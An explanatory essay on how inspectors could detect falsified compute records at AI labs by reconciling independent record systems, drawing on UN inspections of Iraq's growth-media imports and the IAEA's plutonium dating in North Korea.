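# Cross-checking independent record systems to detect fabricated AI lab records

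## What records an AI lab keeps and how comparing them exposes false ones

Cross-checking record systems is a way to test an organization's account of its own activity. An examiner takes two sets of records that separate processes produced about the same events and looks for disagreements. Financial auditors and arms-control inspectors both work this way. For AI, the examiner would be an inspector trying to find out whether a lab ran undeclared research. Most of what the inspector sees will come from the lab itself, so the inspector needs a way to catch false records.

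Suppose a lab declares that a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do most AI computation) was idle for a whole weekend. The job log, the scheduler's record of which program ran on which machines, for whom and when, has no entries for those 48 hours. But the building's electricity meter shows full load throughout. Idle accelerators draw some power but much less than busy ones, so the declaration is hard to reconcile with the meter reading. Up to 480,000 accelerator-hours of computing are missing from the lab's account.

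The disagreement has several possible explanations. Technicians may have stress-tested new machines without going through the scheduler, the meter may also serve a neighboring hall or be faulty, or the lab may have hidden a training run. The inspector can look for other evidence of each. A stress test of new machines implies a recent delivery and probably a maintenance ticket. A neighboring hall has its own job log. A hidden training run would normally have created new files in storage and heavy traffic between machines.

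### The main record systems

A record system here means a set of records that one process produces and one party keeps. A large lab has dozens of them. These eight bear most directly on undeclared research:

| Record system | Who produces it | Who can edit it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | The scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines | The lab's cluster administrators | Programs run, machines used, user, start and end times |
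| Power | Meters at the utility connection, in the building, in the racks and on the chips | The utility for its own meter; the lab or its landlord for the others | Energy drawn in each interval |
| Network | Switches and routers; the telecoms carrier for outside links | The lab's network staff; the carrier for its own records | How much data moved, when, and between which machines |
| Storage | File systems and storage controllers | The lab's storage administrators | Space in use, files written, times of writing |
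| Backups | Backup software or an outside firm | The lab's administrators, or the outside firm | The state of other records on the day of copying |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider's metering system | The provider; the lab can change only its own copy | Rented accelerator-hours, storage and data transfer |
| Purchases | Suppliers and the lab's purchasing department | Each party, in its own ledger | Hardware ordered, delivered and paid for |
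| Payroll | The lab's finance department or a payroll company | That department or company; the tax authority usually holds separate filings | Who worked for the lab, when, and for how much |

The third column matters most to an inspector. If the lab owns the data center, its staff control the job logs, the network and storage records and most of the power readings, and an administrator with rights over one of these may well have rights over the others. The landlord or cloud provider keeps some of the records if the lab rents.

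Payroll is the weakest of the eight record systems for this purpose. It once gave a rough upper limit on how much research a lab could do, because experiments needed people to run them. AI agents aren't on the payroll, and their work is recorded as accelerator-hours or as a charge on a cloud bill.

### Omitted, altered and invented entries

A lab can try to hide an undeclared run (a training run or automated research job that it conceals or mislabels) by omitting, changing, or inventing an entry in the job log. Each shows up in a different comparison of the records.

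The idle weekend is an example of an omitted entry. An examiner can't find an omission by reading the log alone, because every entry in it may be true. The examiner has to start from something the hidden job used or produced, such as megawatt-hours on the meter, terabytes of new files or rented hours on a cloud bill, and then look for the log entries that account for it. Financial auditors call this testing for completeness.

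An altered entry describes a job that did run, but with some field changed, such as 512 machines instead of 4,096 or "customer service" instead of "training". An older copy of the same log exposes the change most directly, which is the main reason to ask for backups. A commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of the record that the lab gave to an outsider at the time, also exposes the change because it won't match an edited record. Without an older copy or a commitment, the examiner has to compare the entry field by field with another record system. Power and network readings are good evidence of how many machines ran and for how long, but much poorer evidence of what the job was for, since a job draws the same power whatever its label. If the lab entered the false label from the start, the backup will contain it too.

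To find invented entries, the examiner works in the opposite direction, picking entries from the log and asking for what each job should have produced, such as output files, network traffic, and a rise in power use at the right hour. Auditors call this testing for occurrence. A lab might invent entries to take credit for safety tests that nobody performed. It might also invent them to hide a real run, which is harder to catch. If the lab replaces the run's log entry with a fictitious, permitted job of the same size and hours, the electricity total still matches the declared total and the completeness test finds nothing.

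To expose that swap, the examiner has to check the content of the fictitious job. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a verifier re-run parts of the declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust. A lab that never ran the declared job has no genuine intermediate results for the verifier to reproduce, so it would have to fabricate some. Whether it could do so convincingly is still an open technical question. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list among the unsolved research problems a test for code and data designed to fool this kind of partial re-run.

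All of these comparisons require a second record. If a lab never switched on traffic logging inside its cluster, or routinely deletes those logs every 30 days, the inspector has nothing to check, even though the lab hasn't forged anything. An agreement would therefore have to specify which records a lab must make, how often, and how long it must keep them. Baker and colleagues discuss the related case of a party that refuses to cooperate with verification. They note that inspectors could presume a violation from the refusal, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Either rule could also apply to missing logs.

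### Reconciliation, independence and physical anchoring

Reconciliation means comparing two record systems that should agree and explaining every difference between them. The explaining takes most of the work because honest records seldom match exactly. Clocks drift apart, a building meter covers cooling and lighting as well as chips, and a job can hold machines for hours while it waits for data. The examiner first converts both sets of records to the same unit and limits them to the same period and machines. To compare job logs with power readings, the examiner estimates how much electricity the declared jobs should have used. The examiner then subtracts everything declared from what was measured to get the residual. The residual should shrink only when the lab supports its explanation with evidence, such as a cooling log or a maintenance ticket.

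Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this for whole data centers, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders verify as much of the registry as they can, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The condition can be written as

N × T − V < R

where N is the number of accelerators, T the hours in the period, V the accelerator-hours that outsiders have verified (idle time included), and R the smallest number of accelerator-hours that a prohibited run would need.

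Suppose a lab has 10,000 accelerators, which supply 7.2 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. If verifiers can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a prohibited run that needs a million. But suppose the 6.9 million included two idle weekends that the verifiers accepted based only on the job log. If the machines were in fact busy, 1.26 million accelerator-hours are unaccounted for, which is enough for the run. Verifiers therefore need to check idle time as carefully as work. They also need to count every site the lab can use, because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run together.

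Comparing two records reveals little if the same person could have written both. Here, two record systems are independent when no single party can change both and neither takes its data from the other. For example, many organizations have an internal dashboard that charges each team for its accelerator-hours. If the dashboard copies its figures from the job log, the two are not independent, and their agreement adds no evidence.

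The first condition fails under common control, where one party has open or hidden power over two sources that an examiner treats as independent. The risk depends on who might be cheating. If the suspect is a company acting alone, the utility's meter and the supplier's ledger are good outside evidence. Scher and Thiergart instead assume a well-resourced state, which may be able to pressure the utility, the supplier and the tax office at once. The eight record systems could then provide no more independent evidence than a single system.

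Records also differ in how far physical measurements can check them. A physically anchored record is tied to a measurable quantity, so a measurement can contradict a false entry. An administratively editable record has no such tie, and a person with the right access can change it without changing anything physical. The clearest example is the purpose field in a job log, which someone can reword without affecting any meter reading.

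Most records fall somewhere in between. The archive of meter readings is a file that somebody can edit, but an inspector can check it against readings from other meters that the same current passed through, which other people may keep. It also matters whether the quantity can still be measured. An inspector can count accelerators today and compare the count with purchase records from two years ago, or check whether the files listed in a storage record are on the disks. But nobody can now measure last March's electricity use, so the inspector has to rely on readings taken at the time, which are only as reliable as their keepers are independent. Each additional keeper makes forgery harder, because the forger has to alter that keeper's records too and make them all agree.

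### Why quantity is easier to check than purpose

No treaty yet defines "restricted automated research". In an agreement, the phrase would probably mean AI research that AI agents carry out largely on their own and that either exceeds an agreed amount or covers a subject on an agreed list. The agents would propose a change to a model, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. The limits on amount and subject are not equally easy to verify.

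The amount of computing a lab does can be measured as chips multiplied by hours. Chips can be counted, come from few suppliers, and turn electricity into heat when they run. The purpose of the computing leaves no such trace, because a model that answers customers' questions and a model that plans experiments can run on the same machines, with much the same software and power draw.

Scher and Thiergart think outside measurements such as power use are likely to be a difficult way to classify what chips are doing against a determined state, though they think temporary access to the code would help. They find it especially promising to physically restrict the connections between chips. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would keep fast connections among themselves but have only a slow connection to everything else, fast enough for the text that a finished model reads and writes but too slow for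 the updates that machines exchange during training. This would hamper a large training run but do much less to limit research agents, which spend much of their time running finished models and can run many small experiments on 128 chips.

Small experiments are also hard to detect by accounting for accelerator-hours. The 300,000 unverified hours in the example above are too few for the million-hour run but enough for 300 experiments of 1,000 hours each. They make up only about 4 percent of the month's total, so measurement error alone could hide them. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over multiple months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A ban on automated research might have to cover uses smaller than that.

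Negotiators would therefore be tempted to write the limit in accelerator-hours and judge purpose from other evidence, such as code review and staff interviews. This is probably sensible, but Baker and colleagues point out that verifying that a lab followed a technical rule does not establish that the rule addressed the danger that prompted it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty restricting automated AI research is in force, and no inspector has ever checked a lab's records under one. There are only a few proposals and some voluntary promises by companies.

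Baker and colleagues offer the most systematic of the proposals. They divide the task into checking that declared uses of computing are what the lab claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, and they describe six "largely independent" layers of verification that could serve both ends:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, for example power meters, whose readings a verifier compares with declared use
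- whistleblower programs
- interviews with personnel
- national intelligence

The layers are deliberately redundant. A full version of any one could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat several. Scher and Thiergart draw on many of the same sources, including chip counts, declared workloads, power readings, whistleblowers and interviews, and add that physical inspections of data centers could begin at once if governments allowed them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) covers some of the same material.

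These designs are untested. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress, and they consider the personnel-based layers the most readily available. Their six layers don't include ordinary business records such as bills, purchase ledgers and payroll, which have the advantage of already existing.

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. It creates no new regulatory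 requirements. On December 3, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

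The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest undefined. The objection is valid, though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter standards.

Neither the accord's four layers nor the December dates include a common standard of access, so what an outsider may see depends on each company's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of theirs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic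 gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and offers deep access for evaluators as a substitute. That access might well extend to job logs.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that, depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's state during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. The list does not include electricity, storage or billing records. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a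 six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's work to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

These assessors have a different task from the inspector's. They examine how models behave and whether safeguards work, mostly on runs that the company has shown them. Having every checkpoint from a declared run would teach an assessor a great deal about that run, but would not reveal whether there was another. Still, people have begun to ask auditors to do something closer to the inspector's job. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators make an industry slowdown verifiable. In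 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko put the idea to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thought it naive. In his view, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and auditors mainly need access to people. To test whether a lab's records are complete, they would also need records that the lab's own people do not keep, starting with the utility's meter readings.

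## Iraq's imported growth media: supplier records against a false declaration

A supplier's sales records are also kept by people outside the lab, and inspectors in Iraq showed how useful such records can be.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check Iraq's declarations. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995), Iraq still denied having had a biological weapons program. It admitted only that ten people had done basic military research at a site called Salman Pak from 1986 to 1990 and had written ten papers on three bacteria. Iraq also said it had destroyed its documents on the banned programs.

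### Nearly 39 tons for the hospitals

The inspectors concentrated on growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. A hospital uses small amounts to identify a patient's infection, while a weapons plant needs tons. In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth media. Iraq said the office had bought it for the Ministry of Health to use in hospital laboratories.

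Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg of growth media a year in total. At that rate the media imported in 1988 would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for four or five. To use them up in five years, the hospitals would have needed to use 7,800 kg a year, 39 times the declared maximum.

Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but the packaging made that hard to believe. Media spoils quickly once a package is opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The office had also bought only a few types of media, which were suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria but did not include the types hospitals use most. UNSCOM then learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found more large packages in Iraq, so the mistake would have had to happen repeatedly. Meanwhile,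 the Ministry of Health went on buying small packs through its own import division. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought 2¼ tons of the same two, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had just received those tons by accident.

Inspectors found about 22 tons of the media still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them all after the Gulf War, along with the records of their distribution and use. It had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. UNSCOM asked what else should have happened if this were true. Hospitals that had lost their supplies would have needed more, but Iraq made no attempt to resupply them, even though it had 22 tons of the same media in good condition. UNSCOM's reasoning follows the earlier test for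 invented entries, applied to a delivery instead of a computing job.

Iraq produced papers to show that a Ministry of Health warehouse had received the media and sent part of it on. It later admitted that it had "recreated" the papers, and said it had destroyed or lost the originals. Flawless papers could have supported the claim that drums reached a warehouse, but hospitals would still have had no use for 17 tons of media.

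The same comparison of purchases with declared needs revealed other problems. Iraq denied ordering anthrax strains suited to weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed the order. Iraq also said bombing had destroyed four container-filling machines at Salman Pak, although it had earlier declared that it had moved all the equipment away and lost none there. It had bought a spray dryer, supposedly to make biological pesticide, but the dryer's specifications suited the much finer particles of a weapon. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the materials, and used part of them, to produce agents for weapons, but it did not claim that the evidence proved a weapons program.

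### How the inspectors got the sellers' figures

UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, described the method in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). More than 200 foreign suppliers sold Iraq major items for its chemical, biological and missile programs. About 80 foreign bank branches handled payments, and dozens of shipping companies moved the goods. Iraq could search its own ministries for incriminating papers, but it could not remove the copies held abroad.

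At first most of the data came from the governments of supplier countries. Inspectors also used labels, serial numbers and shipping marks on items they found to identify the sellers, then asked them what else they had sold. The original packaging of materials found in Iraq led them to a supplier of growth media, which told them the types and quantities Iraq had bought. According to UNMOVIC, this information helped press Iraq into its 1995 disclosures.

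Bank records helped to show which organization was behind a purchase. Iraq paid for many imports by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents documents proving shipment. This leaves records with the buyer's bank, the seller's bank and the seller. According to UNMOVIC, codes in the accounts, contracts and letters of credit identified the organization whose budget had paid. The codes mattered because the import division was a front. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a later history of the program, the division officially belonged to the Ministry of Trade, but its staff belonged to the Technical Research Center, which ran the biological program from 1987. An Iraqi directive of 1986 described the division as the center's "civilian cover".

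Iraq tried to remove this trail too by erasing details from financial documents, and in 1991 UNSCOM found indications that people at the Rafidain Bank had burned records just before an inspection. In 2002 Iraq handed over the import division's ledger of letters of credit. The entries had serial numbers, so inspectors could tell that purchases were missing for 1983, 1985 and 1987. Cash was harder to trace. Iraq insisted that it had made no cash deals for the biological program, only transfers through embassy accounts for small orders. UNMOVIC reported that in its weapons purchases generally, Iraq often paid brokers in cash to avoid creating a paper trail.

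A supplier's records can also contain false information from the buyer. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, a plant it described as an animal feed factory, it stated on the end-user certificate that a different organization would install the machine at a different site. The supplier's file would have identified the machine correctly but given the wrong destination. In other cases, brokers bought goods through third countries, so the manufacturer never dealt with Iraq. Supplier records are therefore much better evidence of what someone sold, and how much, than of who finally used it or why. Some governments also refused to discuss their companies' sales, and others released their most sensitive information only after seeing that the inspectors could keep it secret.

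Because of this secrecy, UNMOVIC notes, Iraq also often named suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of. Iraq knew that inspectors were talking to its suppliers but did not know which ones, or what they had said.

### The second false account

By the spring of 1995, Iraq and UNSCOM were at a stalemate. It ended on July 1, according to UNSCOM's October *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), when Iraq admitted in a short oral presentation that it had had an offensive program and had produced large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam. Iraq still denied putting any agent into weapons.

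Iraq was under pressure from sanctions as well as the import figures, and had told UNSCOM's chairman that it would deal with the biological question in late June if the Security Council looked likely to lift the sanctions. But without the unexplained media and equipment, the inspectors would have had a much weaker case for keeping that question open.

Iraq now had to account for the 17 tons again, this time as material its weapons program had consumed. In July it showed the inspectors a draft. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media consumption to make the missing tons seem explained, and advised Iraq not to submit the draft. Iraq submitted essentially the same account on August 4.

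UNSCOM had published both the import total and the missing amount in April, so Iraq knew what its figures had to add up to. If Iraq worked backward from those numbers, the agreement between imports and consumption was not evidence that the declaration was true, just as a dashboard copied from a job log cannot confirm the log. An inspector who has a figure from an independent source should therefore get the declaration first and reveal the figure afterward, if at all.

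Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the weapons programs, left Baghdad for Jordan on August 7. On August 17, 13 days after making its August declaration, Iraq told UNSCOM to disregard it and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi general sent UNSCOM's chairman to a farm that he said had belonged to Kamel. The team found boxes in a locked chicken house there. They held well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, diskettes and videotapes. Most of the papers concerned nuclear work, but many covered the other programs, and they disproved Iraq's claim to have destroyed everything. UNSCOM doubted that the collection was complete, since it contained nothing from the headquarters of the military industries or the Ministry of Defense archives.

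The order of Iraq's admissions matters for judging the method. Iraq admitted to making agents five weeks before Kamel left, but admitted to the weapons only after he had gone. At the time of the first admission, the inspectors had mainly purchase data, site inspections and contradictions in Iraq's own statements.

### The 89 missiles

The missile accounts were weak in a different way. They had appeared to balance in April, when UNSCOM reported that it had verified the destruction, or accounted for the use, of all 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. The starting figure was sound because a foreign supplier had provided quantities and serial numbers. But the total included 89 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in the summer of 1991 with no inspectors present. In October UNSCOM reported that the true number was 83.

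UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the number of missiles it destroyed to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missile engines. Iraq probably did this to make its account match the supplier's records, which fixed the total imported. It had to declare each imported missile as fired in war, used in a test or destroyed, so a missile used in a secret test would leave the account one short. Adding one to the number destroyed would close the gap. Exaggerating an outflow can hide production in this way, and the exaggeration is hard to detect if nobody watched the destruction.

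A foreign supplier's records also don't cover what its customer makes at home. UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (December 1995) explains that Iraq had to revise the whole missile accounting because the original covered only the 819 imported missiles. Iraq now said that it had produced about 80 major engine subsystems, of which it had rejected 53, used up 17 in testing and destroyed 10. These figures add up to exactly 80, but UNSCOM had no evidence to support them.

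Iraqi scientists found a similar way around import records for growth media. They developed a medium from dairy waste and a corn by-product, according to *Biological Warfare* by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Rihab Taha, the head of the bacterial program, admitted that it would have let Iraq grow bacteria without the inspectors noticing any use of imported media. The group found no direct evidence that anyone had used the medium to make anthrax after 1991.

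### How inspectors misread the gap in 2003

UNSCOM's inspections ended in December 1998 with many quantities still unexplained. UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in November 2002, and UNMOVIC set out the open questions in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* on March 6, 2003. The document's reasoning about anthrax shows how a careful reading of records can go wrong.

Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 liters of anthrax, loaded some into weapons, and destroyed the rest at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNSCOM estimated that the missing media could have yielded 15,000 to 25,000 liters. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq's total stock of biological agents was about 7,000 liters larger than declared, and thought the extra was most likely anthrax from the first two weeks of 1991. A batch of that size would have needed about 140 kg of yeast extract, one of the growth media, which is close to the 167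 kg that Iraq had reported lost or stolen.

UNMOVIC had credible information that Iraq moved bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam for the 1991 Gulf War. By June 1991 Iraq was cleaning the plant to remove signs of the weapons program, and an inspection team could arrive at any time, so bringing the anthrax back would have been reckless. UNMOVIC judged it highly probable that the declared destruction had not taken place. Two weeks before the 2003 invasion, it therefore stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters "was not destroyed and may still exist".

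The Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological agent and no filled weapons, although it recovered some seed cultures an official had kept. The group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its bulk agent in 1991 and 1992, but it could not document that all of the agent was destroyed. Taha told the group that in April 1991 staff had taken some of the anthrax and botulinum bacteria from Al Hakam to a bungalow at Radwaniyah. They were supposed to return the bacteria to Al Hakam for disposal but destroyed them at Radwaniyah instead, and Iraq never told the UN.

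If Taha's account is right, Iraqi officials destroyed the agent but lied about how they did it, and kept up the lie until after the invasion. UNMOVIC was therefore right to disbelieve at least part of the declared story, but wrong to presume from the false account that the agent had not been destroyed.

### Why destruction and concealment leave the same gap

Import records could not have settled the matter. The residual can be written as

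R = I − F − D

where I is the amount imported according to the sellers, F the amount that inspectors have found, and D the amount whose use or destruction they can verify. For the 1988 media, R was 39 − 22 − 0, or 17 tons. But R is itself the sum of two unknowns:

R = U + H

where U is the amount used or destroyed without evidence and H is the amount still hidden. (Measurement error adds a third term, which matters more for plutonium than for drums of powder.) Iraq could have brewed the 17 tons into anthrax, burned them or buried them in a bunker, and R would have been 17 in every case. More precise import figures would have improved the estimate of R without separating U from H.

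To separate them, inspectors need evidence about only one of the two. Excavation provided some for the bombs. Iraq declared 157 bombs filled with biological agent and said it had blown them up, and by March 2003 UNSCOM and UNMOVIC excavations had accounted for 128 of them. Liquid agent was harder to verify. UNSCOM detected live anthrax where Iraq said it had dumped the agent, which was good evidence that Iraq had dumped some but did not establish how much. UNMOVIC concluded in the *Compendium* that inspectors could verify the kind, but not the quantity, of much of what Iraq declared.

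Iraq was largely to blame for its inability to prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons and agent. According to the Iraq Survey Group, its leaders decided in 1991 to hide the biological program and ordered staff to erase the evidence of it. Iraq said it had given the destruction order orally, and no official seemed able to recall the exact date. These choices helped hide the program but later left Iraq with no way to show that the stocks were gone.

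An agreement on AI could reasonably treat missing disposal records as a breach, as with the missing logs discussed earlier. But inspectors should report that breach separately from any claim about how the missing material is being used now. In 2003 the evidence of a breach was strong, but claims about what Iraq was then doing with the material rested mostly on the missing records.

### Who holds the outside figures on an AI lab

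Chip sellers are the closest equivalent to Iraq's media supplier. They know how many accelerators they shipped, which models, when and to whom, and each chip or board normally has a serial number. Suppose sellers' records show 50,000 accelerators delivered to a lab over two years, and inspectors count 44,000. The lab says it scrapped the other 6,000 because they were faulty or out of date. This may well be true, since accelerators fail and labs replace them. But 6,000 accelerators running for 30 days supply 4.3 million accelerator-hours, more than four times what the prohibited run in the earlier example needed.

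Without disposal records, the inspector has the same problem UNMOVIC had. A recycler's list of serial numbers would resolve much of it, especially if an inspector had watched some of the destruction. Without such a list, someone may still be able to find and count the remains of scrapped chips, as with the bombs.

Server makers can add delivery addresses, which may lead to a building that the lab never declared. They also know how they configured the machines, which is the closest parallel to the drum evidence in Iraq. A lab that declares only small, separate experiments but orders thousands of accelerators linked by one very fast network needs to explain the order. But the inference is weaker than in Iraq, because companies also link many chips to run large finished models for customers.

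Cloud companies hold the figures for computing that the lab rents and that no count of its own hardware would include. Their records cover accelerator-hours by account, so an inspector would also need to know which accounts belong to the lab's subsidiaries, contractors or friends. Iraq's import division is a reminder that the name on the purchase may be a cover. Power companies know how much electricity a site used and, usually earlier, how much capacity its owner asked for. A request for 200 megawatts at a site declared as offices would justify a visit. (How these figures compare with the lab's own purchasing and job records is the subject of later sections.)

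All four kinds of record can have the same gaps as the records of Iraq's suppliers. A lab can buy through resellers in other countries, or generate electricity on site, in which case the gas supplier has the useful figures. A lab may also belong to the same company as its suppliers. Google designs its own accelerators, runs a large cloud business and trains frontier models, so much of the evidence that outside suppliers could provide about another lab would come from Google itself. An inspector there would have to go further up the supply chain, to the factories that make the chips.

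## North Korea's plutonium: a physical measurement against a written history

North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so inspectors could not get the total from a foreign seller as they had in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, instead compared North Korea's account with samples of the plutonium and its waste.

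North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods reportedly contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which the operators recovered about 90 (Albright 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*), far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

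A reactor creates plutonium inside its uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which leaves radioactive waste containing traces of plutonium. Each such operation is called a campaign. Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium.

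### Dating plutonium by its americium

Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241. Half of any amount decays in 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none, and more builds up at a known rate. If A is the number of americium-241 atoms in a sample and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms left, the years since purification are

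t = 14.35 × log₂(1 + A/P)

Americium-241 also decays, but too slowly to matter over a few years. One year after purification, there are about 5 americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. After two years there are about 10, and after three years about 16.

If North Korea had run only one campaign, all the glove-box samples should have given the same date. According to Albright, they pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA was less specific in public. Its director general, Hans Blix, gave no dates in an April briefing to the UN Security Council and said only that there should have been "several such operations" (IAEA, 1993).

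The method works on a trace of material and requires no records from the operator. But the ratio is the same in a smear as in a kilogram, so it doesn't show how much plutonium there is. Purifying the plutonium again also resets the measured date, so the 1991 date alone could have meant that workers had purified the 1990 batch a second time.

### Plutonium and waste from different fuel

A second comparison pointed to additional fuel. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Chemical separation does not change that share, so it should have been the same in the declared plutonium and in the traces left in its waste, but it was not. Blix compared the two to "two gloves which don't match", because there should also have been waste matching the declared plutonium and plutonium matching the declared waste somewhere. The samples also indicated that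 the reactor had irradiated the fuel more than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor. According to Albright, some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not those in the glove boxes. Mixing in old plutonium would add americium and make a sample look older, so it might explain a date of 1989 but could not explain 1991. North Korea provided few operating records to support its explanations.

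Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, judged that the sampling methods had surprised the North Koreans and that traditional inspections might have missed the discrepancies. Unlike Iraq when it prepared its second false account, North Korea apparently did not know which figures it would have to match.

### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA could not tell how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. Its inspectors thought North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from a small research reactor supplied by Russia, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have removed much more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor than it admitted. That reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989. Albright estimated that the operators could have unloaded half or all of the fuel in that time, and that this fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, enough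 for one or two bombs.

To narrow the range, the IAEA looked for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, Blix told the Security Council, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. US satellite photographs showed two likely storage sites at Yongbyon. At one, somebody had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. At the other, earth hid the lower floor of a two-story building. IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992 but saw only a one-story military store. Albright adds that they had to leave their instruments at a checkpoint.

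According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites on February 9, 1993. The agreement allowed special inspections when the information a country provided was inadequate. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the other information. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on April 1 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

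North Korea later suspended its withdrawal but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. The IAEA had another chance to check its plutonium history in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions and measure how long they had been inside. If nearly all the fuel dated from 1986, North Korea could not have removed much of it in 1989. North Korea refused and offered samples from the storage pond instead. These were useless to the IAEA because nobody would know where in the reactor each rod had been. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, concludes that the hasty unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history.

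### Three streams of information

The IAEA sorts its information into three kinds: what a country declares, what inspectors find, and everything else, including satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. North Korea's declaration gave inspectors a specific claim to test, the samples contradicted it, and the satellite images showed them where to look. The images alone would have been weaker evidence, since a buried building can have many uses.

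According to its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA also matches the shipments of nuclear material that one country reports against the receipts that another reports, and asks about any it cannot match. The same check would work for chip sales if both the seller and the buyer had to report them.

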